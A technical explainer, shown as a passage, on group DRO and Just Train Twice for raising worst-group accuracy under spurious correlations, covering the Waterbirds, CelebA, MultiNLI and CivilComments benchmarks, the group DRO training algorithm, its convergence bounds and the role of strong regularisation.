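# Group DRO and Just Train Twice: improving accuracy on the worst group, with and without group labels

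## Groups, spurious correlations and worst-group accuracy

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) and Just Train Twice (JTT) are methods for training classifiers, programs that assign each input one of a fixed set of labels. Standard training aims for high accuracy over all the data, and a classifier can reach it while failing on most members of a small subset. Both methods try to raise accuracy on the subset where the classifier does worst. Group DRO directly minimises the loss on that subset, so it needs a label on every training example showing which subset the example belongs to. JTT does not need these subset labels for training examples. It trains one model briefly, then trains a second model on data in which the examples the first model misclassified are repeated many times.

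*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) studied group DRO in large neural networks, and *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) proposed JTT. The papers have three datasets in common, of which Waterbirds is the easiest to picture.

### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cropping birds out of photographs from one collection, which gives the species and outline of every bird, and placing them on scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, are labelled "waterbird", and all other species are labelled "landbird". The water backgrounds show oceans or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. A classifier has to predict the type of bird. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of each type appear on the matching background.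 *ExMap* (2024), a paper on a later method, lists the exact counts, from which the shares below are calculated.

| Combination | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |

(Anyone who looks these counts up elsewhere should be careful. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, and Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, print them with the labels swapped, so that the 56 images appear as landbirds on water.)

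A classifier that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever the background is water, and "landbird" otherwise, gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, an accuracy of 95.0%. Its 240 mistakes are all 184 landbirds on water and all 56 waterbirds on land, so its accuracy on each of those two combinations is 0%. Someone who saw only the 95% would think it recognizes birds fairly well, although it uses no information about them. (Answering "landbird" every time scores 76.8%, because that share of the images shows landbirds.) Trained networks fail less completely, but in the same pattern. With standard training, Sagawa and colleagues measured 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst combination.

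### The definitions

The background in Waterbirds is a *spurious attribute*, a property of the input that goes with the label in most of the training data but does not determine it. Spurious attributes also occur in datasets that were not designed to contain them. Kirichenko and colleagues note that most of the "butterfly" photographs in ImageNet, a large public image collection, also show flowers. They also cite networks for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital.

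A *group* is a subset of the data that the researcher fixes in advance. Usually each group is one combination of label and spurious attribute, so two types of bird and two backgrounds give four groups. A *minority group* is a small group, usually one where the spurious correlation does not hold, as in the last two rows of the table.

Training adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, to lower a *loss*: a number that says how badly the model's output on an example fits the correct label. The standard procedure is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which minimises the average loss over the n training examples:

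$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{\ell_1(\theta)+\ell_2(\theta)+\dots+\ell_n(\theta)}{n}$$

Here ℓ₁(θ) is the loss on the first training example, ℓ₂(θ) the loss on the second, and so on. Every example has the same weight in the sum, so a group's total weight is proportional to its size. Waterbirds on land contribute only 56 of the 4,795 terms.

For judging a finished model, researchers mostly replace the loss with a plain count of errors. The 0-1 loss is 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Liu and colleagues define the *worst-group error* as the largest of the groups' expected 0-1 losses:

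$$\max_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ell_{0\text{-}1}(x,y;\theta)\mid g\right]$$

Here x is an input, y is its label, 𝒢 is the set of groups, and the expectation is the error rate within group g. *Worst-group accuracy* is one minus the highest of these error rates, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The background-only classifier has a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

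*Average accuracy* relates to the same group accuracies in a different way. If group g makes up a share α of the data, then

$$\text{average accuracy}=\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\alpha_g\cdot\text{accuracy}_g$$

A model can therefore misclassify every waterbird on land and lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is worth measuring because it is a lower bound on average accuracy for every possible mix of these groups. If the shares change after training, for example because a user's photographs come from a place where gulls nest in woodland, the new average is still a weighted mean of the same group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest one. The bound applies only to the groups chosen, and a different choice of groups can give a different bound.

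### How researchers measure it

Researchers divide a dataset into three parts. They train the model on the *training set*, use the *validation set* to choose settings such as how long to train, and compute the final score on the *test set*, whose examples played no role in either step. An *overparameterised* model is large enough to fit every training example, including the rare ones. *Regularisation* is anything that stops a model from fitting the training data perfectly, such as penalising large parameters or stopping training early. Both Sagawa and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard image network, for images and BERT, a language model, for text. Both networks had already been trained on other data.

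Sagawa and colleagues split each bird type evenly between land and water backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation and test sets, but not in the training set. The 5,794 test images therefore include 642 waterbirds on land, instead of the about 68 that the training proportions would have given. The 1,199 validation images include 133 instead of about 14. Without the even split, the rare groups would have been too small to measure accuracy on.

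As a result, the raw test average means little. The background-only classifier gets exactly half of the balanced test set right. Sagawa and colleagues instead weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set, which gives this classifier 95%. They also warn that in practice a validation set would usually be a random slice of the training data, with the same skew, and that choosing settings by worst-group accuracy might then be harder and noisier. Results on Waterbirds therefore come from easier conditions than most users will have. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) uses the change in proportions to test a method for transferring between populations, with the training images as one population and all 6,993 others as the second.

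### Faces, sentences and comments

Researchers in this area often use three more datasets. For CivilComments, the table shows the simplified division into four groups that they use for training. They use a finer division for scoring.

| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | blond or not | gender | 162,770 | blond men: 1,387 |
| MultiNLI | entailment, neutral or contradiction | negation words | 206,175 | entailment with negation: 1,521 |
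| CivilComments | toxic or not | mention of an identity | 269,038 | toxic, no identity mentioned: 12,731 |

CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces, which, unlike the Waterbirds images, were not composed to create a correlation. The correlation also differs in kind, because gender makes blond hair more or less likely but most people of either gender are not blond. Idrissi and colleagues count 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men as blond. A classifier that saw only gender would therefore do best to answer "not blond" for everyone, which would score 85.1% on average and 0% on blond people of both genders. The rarity of the blond label is by itself responsible for much of the low worst-group accuracy.

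"Minority" is also ambiguous here. Liu and colleagues list non-blond women as a minority group because the correlation fails for them, yet with 71,629 training images they are the largest of the four groups. ERM does worst on blond men, and the test set has only 180 of them, so a single photograph changes the worst-group accuracy by more than half a point. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 3.7 points, so a gap of two or three points in worst-group accuracy between two methods on CelebA is weak evidence on its own that one is better.

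MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs for natural language inference. The model must predict whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The crowd workers who wrote the second sentences often produced a contradiction by adding a negation. Sagawa and colleagues therefore used the presence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the second sentence as the spurious attribute, which gives six groups when combined with the three labels. Among pairs with such a word, 76.1% are contradictions, compared with 30.0% among the rest. But only about 7% of pairs contain one, so a classifier that predicted "contradiction" for those pairs and "entailment" for all others would be right 38% of the time, barely better than guessing among three labels.

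The official MultiNLI test set is scored through an online leaderboard that does not report accuracy by group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore pooled the public data and made their own split, with 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. The worst group is not always the smallest. On MultiNLI, the ERM model of Liu and colleagues did worst on neutral pairs with a negation word, which have 1,992 training examples, and better on entailment pairs with a negation word, which have 1,521.

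CivilComments comes from a news-site commenting platform that closed in 2017 and released its archive. According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), at least ten people rated the toxicity of each comment, and the score is the fraction who found it toxic. The version used here comes from *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts between training and test data. It has about 450,000 comments, and the training and test comments come from different articles. A classifier may treat the mere mention of a group of people as a sign of toxicity. In the training data, 16.4% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the others.

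The scoring uses eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religion, Black and White. Each has a toxic and a non-toxic group, which makes 16 groups. The groups overlap, so a comment about Black women counts in two of them, while a comment that mentions none of the eight identities counts in none. As a result, the average accuracy is not a weighted mean of the group accuracies. Group DRO in its usual form cannot handle overlapping groups, so Liu and colleagues trained it on four groups, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any identity. They still scored it on the 16.

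### Neighbouring problems

High worst-group accuracy is a different aim from equal accuracy. Some fairness research tries to equalise the loss across groups. A coin flip does that perfectly on Waterbirds, with 50% accuracy in every group, while a model with 99% on one group and 80% on another is less equal but has a better worst group. Because the definition takes a maximum over groups, making the majority worse off does not in itself improve the score. In practice a method may still give up some accuracy on large groups to gain it on small ones, and this does not lower the worst-group score unless a large group becomes the worst one.

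Adversarial robustness concerns inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make the model fail, often too slightly for a person to notice. In the group setting, nobody alters the inputs. A picture of a gull in front of a forest is ordinary, but the frequency of such pictures changes between training and use. A model with high worst-group accuracy may still be easy to fool with altered pixels.

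Group robustness is harder to distinguish from domain generalisation, where the test data come from sources absent from training, such as a new hospital. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) uses CivilComments to illustrate the difference. Comments about each identity appear in both the training and test data, so the test measures performance on parts of a population that were already represented in training. *WILDS* calls this a subpopulation shift. Waterbirds also fits this description, but only barely, because its training set has just 56 images of waterbirds on land. A method can still give those images more weight in the loss or show them to the model more often, which would be impossible if there were none.

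## Group DRO: minimising the loss of the worst group

ERM fits a model to the mix of examples in the training data, so a low average loss is reassuring only if the test data have roughly the same mix. *Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) starts from a whole set of distributions that the test data might follow, and looks for the model that does best under the worst of them:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\left[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\right]$$

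Here 𝒬 is the *uncertainty set*, Q is one distribution in it, and "sup" (supremum) means the highest value that a fixed model's expected loss can reach or approach across the distributions in 𝒬. The goal is to choose θ to make this value as low as possible. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to Scarf's 1958 work on inventory management.

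The supremum bounds the test loss for every test distribution in 𝒬, so we don't need to know in advance which one will occur. The bound is not guaranteed for distributions outside 𝒬. A larger 𝒬 covers more distributions, but training may then have to account for some that will never occur.

### When the set is too large

A common choice for 𝒬 is a *divergence ball*, which contains every distribution within a chosen distance of the training distribution. The distance is often an f-divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and the best-known example is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. An advantage of a ball is that it requires no knowledge of groups. In effect, each training example can have its own weight, as long as the total change in weights stays within a budget.

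The worst distribution in the ball then puts its weight on whichever examples have the highest loss, and these may be mislabelled or garbled. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an imaginary collection of six sentences, one of them ungrammatical and extremely rare. A language model that has to do equally well on every small subset of the sentences gives the ungrammatical one as high a probability as the others.

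Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that there is a further problem for classification. The 0-1 loss treats all mistakes alike, so the worst distribution in the ball moves as much weight as the budget allows from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones. The resulting error rate depends only on the ordinary error rate and the budget. With a KL budget of 0.5, for example, any classifier with 5% errors has a worst-case error of about 38%. The Waterbirds classifier that looks only at the background, and gets every landbird on water wrong, would have the same worst-case error as one that spread its 5% of errors evenly over the four groups. Ranking classifiers by worst-case error therefore gives the same order as ranking them by average accuracy, except that all classifiers whose worst-case error reaches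 100% tie.

Training uses a smoother loss than the 0-1 loss, but Hu and colleagues found that this does not fix the method. For binary classification, they showed that any solution of the ball problem also solves, at least to first order, an ordinary ERM problem with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers.

### Mixtures of known groups

Group DRO restricts the set by using prior knowledge about what might change. Let P_g be the distribution of examples within group g, and let there be m groups. The uncertainty set contains every mixture of the groups:

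$$\mathcal{Q}=\left\{\sum_{g=1}^{m}q_g P_g\ :\ q_g\ge 0,\ \sum_{g=1}^{m}q_g=1\right\}$$

Group DRO can move weight between groups but not within them. In Waterbirds, all 56 photographs of waterbirds on land must gain or lose weight together, so one mislabelled photograph cannot attract weight by itself. The set of distributions that group DRO considers is still very wide. It includes one in which every picture shows a waterbird on land, although such pictures make up 1.2% of the training data.

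There are infinitely many mixtures, but the worst one is always a single group (or a tie between several). Like average accuracy, the expected loss under a mixture is a weighted mean of the group values, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.0. An even mixture has a loss of 0.6, and a mixture with 90% of the harder group has a loss of 0.92. Only the harder group alone reaches 1.0. In the language of linear programming, the set of weights is a simplex, and a linear function on a simplex reaches its maximum at a corner. The supremum over all mixtures therefore reduces to a maximum over m numbers, and with training data in place of the unknown distributions the objective becomes

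$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell_i(\theta)$$

where n_g is the number of training examples in group g. Because each sum has its own divisor, a group's size no longer determines its influence. The average over 56 waterbirds on land counts as much as the average over 3,498 landbirds on land. Training needs the group of every example, but the finished model receives only the input x, so nobody has to supply group labels at test time.

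Because group DRO minimises the maximum group loss, a group so noisy that no model can do well on it sets the value of the objective, and improvements on other groups don't change it. Zhang and colleagues suggest minimising the average of the k highest group losses instead. Oren and colleagues subtract from each group's loss an estimate of the part that no model could avoid. Plain group DRO works best when all groups are about equally learnable.

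### The training algorithm

Computing the worst group's loss exactly would take a pass through the whole training set before every update. Sagawa and colleagues avoid this by keeping a running weight for each group. They write the objective as a game between two players, where L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g=1}^{m}q_g L_g(\theta)$$

One player adjusts the model θ to lower the weighted loss, and the other adjusts the weights q to raise it. All weights start at 1/m. Each training step then does the following:

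1. Pick a group g at random, with the same probability for every group, and draw an example (x, y) from it.
2. Multiply the weight of that group by exp(η_q · ℓ(θ; (x, y))), where η_q is a small step size. The higher the loss, the more the weight grows.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Move the model's parameters down the gradient of the example's loss, multiplied by the group's new weight: θ ← θ − η_θ · q_g · ∇ℓ(θ; (x, y)).

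Each group is equally likely to be drawn, so the group's weight affects only the size of the movement in the last step. Averaged over the draw, the movement is in the direction of gradient descent on the weighted sum in the game, as needed by the player trying to lower that sum. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues draw small batches rather than single examples and add momentum, which carries part of each movement over to the next. They report that the time for a pass through the data differs from that of ordinary training by less than 5%, since most of the computation goes into the loss and its gradient.

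### A worked update

The weight update is easier to follow if each step uses every group's average loss, which removes sampling noise. If two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, equal starting weights and η_q = 0.01, the first step changes the easier group's weight to 0.5 · e^0.002 and the harder group's to 0.5 · e^0.01. After renormalising, the harder group's weight is 0.502, only slightly above its starting value of 0.5.

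Each step multiplies the ratio between the two weights by e^(0.01 · 0.8) = e^0.008, and renormalising does not change this ratio. If the losses stayed constant for 100 steps, the ratio would be e^0.8, or about 2.23, and the harder group would have 2.23/3.23 ≈ 0.69 of the weight. The later values follow in the same way.

| Steps at constant losses | Ratio of weights | Weight of the harder group |
|---|---|---|
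| 0 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.502 |
| 100 | 2.23 | 0.690 |
| 500 | 54.6 | 0.982 |
| 1,000 | 2,981 | 0.9997 |

In the sampled version, each step raises the weight of only one group. With two groups, each is sampled in about half of the steps, so the weights change half as fast, and after 100 steps the harder group would have a weight of about 0.60.

In practice the losses change, because the growing weight on the harder group makes training focus more on reducing its loss. Suppose that after 100 steps this loss has fallen to 0.2, the same as the other group's. The weights then stay at 0.69 and 0.31. They depend on the sum of all past losses, so they move back towards each other only if the other group's loss becomes the higher one. Keeping the weights unequal is useful, since the model may need the extra weight on the originally harder group to keep the two losses equal.

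If the group weights start equal and every group is sampled equally often, the first steps of group DRO are nearly the same as training on data in which every group is equally common. The two procedures become less alike as the group losses diverge.

### What the earlier versions did

Hu and colleagues used a group objective before Sagawa and colleagues did. They divided the data into categories supplied by the user and allowed only the proportions of the categories to change. They kept a divergence budget, but applied it to the category weights instead of the individual examples. With the KL divergence, the weights that give the highest loss have an exact formula. A category with n_s examples and average loss R_s receives a share proportional to n_s · exp(R_s/γ), where a search finds the value of γ that uses up the budget. The update above also uses an exponential, but this formula uses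 the current losses over the full training set and does not depend on earlier weights.

They tested linear classifiers on four datasets in which subcategories of the labels changed their proportions. On all four, training against a ball around the individual examples gave a higher worst-case error than ERM, and training against category shifts gave a lower one. In a letter-recognition task, the errors were 60.1% for the ball, 52.1% for ERM and 43.0% for the category version. The category version's lower error is unsurprising, because the researchers scored all three methods by the quantity it minimises. It is more telling that the ball did worse than ERM, which involves no robust training. The category version also had a higher ordinary error on the letter-recognition task, at 34.2% compared with 17.5% for ERM.

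Oren and colleagues needed an algorithm that could train neural language models without a full pass over the data at each step. Their groups were topics that another program had inferred from the text. They capped each topic's weight at a fixed multiple of its share of the training data, and kept a running average of each topic's loss. At every step, they ranked the topics from highest average loss to lowest and gave each its maximum weight in turn until the weights added up to 1. The weights could therefore jump when two topics changed places in the ranking.

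Sagawa and colleagues replaced the ranking with the gradual exponential update and dropped the cap and the budget, so any mixture is possible. In the two-group example, a rule that picks the worst group would move all the weight to the harder group at once (or as much as the cap allows), whereas the exponential rule moves that group's weight from 0.500 to 0.502. They report that the older rule was unstable in some settings, but give no measurements. The gradual update also let them prove that the algorithm converges.

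### How fast it converges

The proof concerns the average of the parameter values over all T steps, not the last values. Let ε_T be the worst group's expected loss at this average, minus the lowest worst-group loss that any allowed model achieves. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T]\ \le\ 2m\sqrt{\frac{10\left(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\log m\right)}{T}}$$

The bound assumes that the loss lies between 0 and B_ℓ, that its gradient has length at most B_∇, and that the allowed parameters form a convex set and have length at most B_Θ. Most importantly, it assumes that the loss is a convex function of the parameters, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Logistic regression with bounded inputs and parameters meets these assumptions, but deep networks do not, so the evidence that the algorithm works for the models in the group DRO experiments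 is empirical.

The bound shrinks as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many steps. Doubling the number of groups m slightly more than doubles the bound, because m also appears in the logarithm, and offsetting this takes about four times as many steps. The number of examples needed to guarantee an error of ε therefore grows as m² log m/ε².

The factor m comes from the uniform sampling. At each step the algorithm observes the loss of only one of the m groups. For its estimates of the group losses to be right on average, it has to use m times the observed loss for that group and zero for all the others. With 64 groups, the estimate for any given group is therefore zero at most steps and 64 times its loss when the group is sampled. These estimates are very noisy, which increases the bound.

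Zhang and colleagues showed that drawing one example from every group at each step removes the problem. Each step then uses m examples, but the number of steps no longer has a factor of m², so the total falls to the order of m log m/ε². If all the constants in the two bounds are set to 1 and the target error is 0.1, the bound of Sagawa and colleagues requires about 153,000 examples for four groups, and the newer bound about 38,000. For 64 groups, the figures are about 85 million and 1.3 million. These are worst-case guarantees, and real runs may need far fewer examples.

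The algorithm can achieve the same total with a single example per step if it picks the group according to the current weights instead of uniformly. The model's update then needs no extra multiplication, because harder groups already come up more often. Updating the weights becomes a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, where a player chooses one machine at a time and sees only what that machine pays. Researchers have studied such problems for decades and have methods for controlling the noise. *Near-Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (Soma, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2022) brought this idea to group DRO.

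Two early proofs had errors. The first version of *Near-Optimal Algorithms* (2022) claimed a rate without the logarithm. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that its proof used a mixture of groups chosen in advance, whereas the worst mixture depends on the final model. Soma and colleagues published a corrected version in 2025, which proves the rate with the logarithm and keeps the faster one only for a weaker measure of error. Haghtalab and colleagues (2022) had a related problem. They drew one example from each group and reused these examples for m steps, but after two steps the model depended on the examples, so their losses were no longer fair estimates. They switched to a bandit method in 2023.

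Soma and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Suppose the losses in each of m groups are coin flips with an average of 0.5, except that one group may have an average of 0.5 + ε. Telling these two averages apart takes on the order of 1/ε² flips. Any group could be the bad one, so the algorithm has to test them all, which takes on the order of m/ε² flips in total. Only a logarithmic factor remains open. More recently, Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán, in *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, studied easier problems, in which only a few groups are clearly harder than the others for any given model.

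*Near-Optimal Algorithms* compared the bandit methods with the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues, using linear models on census data with six groups and on artificial data with 10, 50 and 100 groups. The bandit methods converged faster, and the difference grew with the number of groups, as the theory predicts. The gain is less important for the image and text benchmarks in this field. Waterbirds and CelebA have four groups, so the bound improves by a factor of about four, and it does not cover neural networks.

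The analysis of Zhang and colleagues also differs from practice because it assumes a supply of fresh examples from each group, while most training runs go through a fixed dataset many times. *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2024) develops a method for fixed datasets, but even perfect convergence guarantees a low worst-group loss only on the training data.

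### Why not choose the weights once?

A simpler method is to run ordinary training with a fixed weight for each group, usually the inverse of the group's frequency, so that rare groups count as much as common ones. Sagawa and colleagues prove that suitable fixed weights exist when the loss is convex. Their Proposition 1 assumes a continuous, convex loss and an uncertainty set and model family that are convex and compact (closed and bounded, in the case of the parameters). If θ* minimises the worst-case loss, then the uncertainty set contains a distribution Q* such that θ* also minimises the average loss under Q*. The proof uses a minimax theorem. Under these assumptions, it makes no difference which player moves first, so the game has a *saddle point*, a pair (θ*, Q*) at which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. The model's player therefore cannot reduce the average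 loss under Q* by moving away from θ*.

In an example with one parameter θ between 0 and 1, group A has the loss θ² and group B has the loss 4(1−θ)². The worst-group loss is lowest at θ = 2/3, where both groups have the same loss of about 0.44. Ordinary training reaches this point with weights of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. With equal weights, it reaches θ = 0.8, where A has a loss of 0.64 and B a loss of 0.16. Equal weights favour B too much because its loss is steeper, so B needs a smaller weight than A. The right weights here don't depend on the sizes of the groups, so inverse frequency is only a rule of thumb.

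The right weights Q* exist, but finding them requires knowing the solution θ*. Sagawa and colleagues point out that doing so amounts to solving the dual of the original problem, so fixed reweighting saves no work. Group DRO updates its weights during training to search for Q* and θ* together.

For non-convex losses, suitable fixed weights may not exist at all. The counterexample of Sagawa and colleagues has two data points and a model that can fit either of them well but not both. It is enough to consider three settings of the model (the zeros here are chosen for simple arithmetic):

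| Setting | Loss on point 1 | Loss on point 2 | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits point 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Compromise | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fits point 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The compromise has the lowest worst-case loss. Its weighted average is 0.6 for any weights that add up to 1. One of the two points must have a weight of at least 0.5, and the setting that fits this point has a weighted average of at most 0.5, so the compromise never minimises a weighted average. The two objectives therefore have different solutions here. This does not prove that the group DRO algorithm would find the compromise, because each of its steps also follows the gradient of a weighted average and the convergence proof does not apply here.

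Sagawa and colleagues tested whether the difference matters for real networks by comparing ERM, upweighting and group DRO on three datasets. For upweighting, they sampled every group with equal probability. They tried the same range of ℓ2 penalties for each method, including strong ones. Without strong regularisation, a large network fits every training example, so the loss is close to zero in every group and group DRO has almost nothing to compare. They stopped training each method at the point with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The table gives test accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations in brackets for the worst group.

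| Dataset | Average: ERM | Average: upweighting | Average: group DRO | Worst group: ERM | Worst group: upweighting | Worst group: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 | 63.7 (1.9) | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) |
| CelebA | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 (3.7) | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 66.4 (1.6) | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) |

On the two image datasets, upweighting achieves most of group DRO's improvement over ERM. Group DRO leads upweighting by a further 3.4 points on Waterbirds and 5.6 on CelebA, about 2.0 and 1.5 standard errors, assuming the two methods' measurements are independent. These standard errors reflect only the random selection of test examples, not variation between training runs, so the lead is suggestive at best. Group DRO also had the advantage of an extra tuned term that gives small groups more weight. In separate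 Waterbirds experiments without this term and with less tuning, group DRO reached 84.6% and 86.0%, below upweighting's 88.0%.

MultiNLI is different. Group DRO leads upweighting by 12.9 points, about six standard errors, and Sagawa and colleagues did not evaluate the extra term on this dataset. Upweighting is 1.6 points below ERM, which is within the noise, but it clearly did not help. Their explanation is that it overemphasised the rarest group and fitted it closely at the expense of the others. (The paper has "extremely low training accuracy" for that group, where the sense requires low loss.)

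Upweighting probably worked less well on MultiNLI because the smallest group there, entailment with a negation word, is not the hardest. The ERM model of Liu and colleagues did worst on neutral pairs with a negation word. Inverse-frequency weighting gives the most extra weight to the smallest group, however well the model already does on it. Group DRO's weights depend on the losses, so a group that the model has learned stops gaining weight relative to the rest. Rarity alone cannot explain the difference, because equal sampling raises the smallest group's share by a factor of about 23 in MultiNLI, compared with about 21 in Waterbirds and 29 in CelebA, where upweighting worked well.

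## Why group DRO needs strong regularisation

Group DRO moves weight towards the group with the highest training loss, so it has an effect only while the groups' losses differ. In a large network trained for long enough, the losses hardly differ. If two groups have training losses of 0.001 and 0.004, 1,000 updates at these losses with a step size of 0.01 raise the harder group's weight from 0.500 to only 0.507, compared with 0.9997 in the earlier example with losses of 0.2 and 1.0.

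Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO with ordinary training settings was no better than ERM on the worst group in two of their three datasets. They argued that group DRO needs regularisation strong enough to stop the network from fitting the training data perfectly.

### The argument

The argument starts by splitting each group's test loss into two parts:

$$\text{test loss}_g=\text{training loss}_g+\delta_g$$

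The second part, δ_g, is the group's *generalisation gap*, the amount by which its loss on new examples exceeds its loss on the training examples. Group DRO lowers the largest training loss, but nothing in its objective refers to δ_g. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. A large network can fit every training example, which brings the training loss close to zero in every group.
2. The average loss and the largest group loss are then both close to zero, and neither can fall below zero. A model that is optimal for ERM is therefore also optimal for group DRO.
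3. If this model does badly on new examples from some group, the cause must be that group's generalisation gap, because its training loss is almost zero.
4. Regularisation shrinks the gaps, so high training accuracy in a group leads to high test accuracy. It also prevents a perfect fit, so the model must do worse on some examples than on others. ERM settles this trade-off by group size, while group DRO settles it in favour of the worst group.

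ERM and group DRO can share an optimum and still learn different models. A large network has many parameter settings with almost zero training loss, and these can give different predictions on new inputs. The two methods weight the groups differently early in training, when the losses are still large, so they could end at different settings. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that the two methods end at nearly the same model if the model is linear or an extremely wide network, under further assumptions about the training. They also proved that an ℓ2 penalty makes little difference unless it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. Experiments are needed to find out whether the same is true of ordinary networks such as ResNet-50 and BERT.

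### What happens under standard training

Sagawa and colleagues first trained both methods until the networks fitted the training data. They trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds for 300 epochs (passes through the training set) and on CelebA for 50 epochs, and BERT on MultiNLI for 20 epochs. The table shows the accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | Method | Worst group, training | Worst group, test | Average, test |
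|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 100.0 | 60.0 | 97.3 |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 100.0 | 76.9 | 97.4 |
| CelebA | ERM | 99.9 | 41.1 | 94.8 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 100.0 | 41.1 | 94.7 |
| MultiNLI | ERM | 99.9 | 65.7 | 82.5 |
| MultiNLI | Group DRO | 99.0 | 66.4 | 82.0 |

All six models classify at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group, which leaves almost nothing for either objective to improve. The failures appear only on new examples. For ERM on Waterbirds, average accuracy is 2.7 points lower on the test set than on the training set, while worst-group accuracy is 40 points lower. The drops are 5.2 and 58.8 points on CelebA, and 17.4 and 34.2 points on MultiNLI.

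These networks fit the training data almost perfectly even though they had some regularisation. ResNet-50 had a weak ℓ2 penalty and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using statistics from each batch. BERT had dropout, which switches off random units during training.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, had earlier found something similar with fixed weights. Giving some examples more weight had less and less effect as training went on. An ℓ2 penalty or batch normalisation restored part of the effect, but dropout did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the work and also found no benefit from dropout, but found that ℓ2 penalties helped only when the training data were balanced. The penalties may therefore not help in the present problem, where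 the groups are very unequal in size.

### Strong ℓ2 penalties

An ℓ2 penalty adds λ‖θ‖² to the training objective, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Larger parameters then lower the objective only if they improve the fit by more than they increase the penalty. The default λ for ResNet-50 is 0.0001. Sagawa and colleagues raised it to 1.0 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA, where the lower value was enough to control overfitting. In separate experiments they used the default penalty but stopped training early. The table gives the worst-group accuracies for both kinds of regularisation.

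| Regularisation | Dataset | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | CelebA | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

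On Waterbirds, the same penalty lowered ERM's worst-group test accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3% and raised group DRO's from 76.9% to 84.6%. Under standard training, the ERM network had memorised all 56 training images of waterbirds on land. With the penalty, it classified only 20 of them correctly, a training accuracy of 35.7% on that group.

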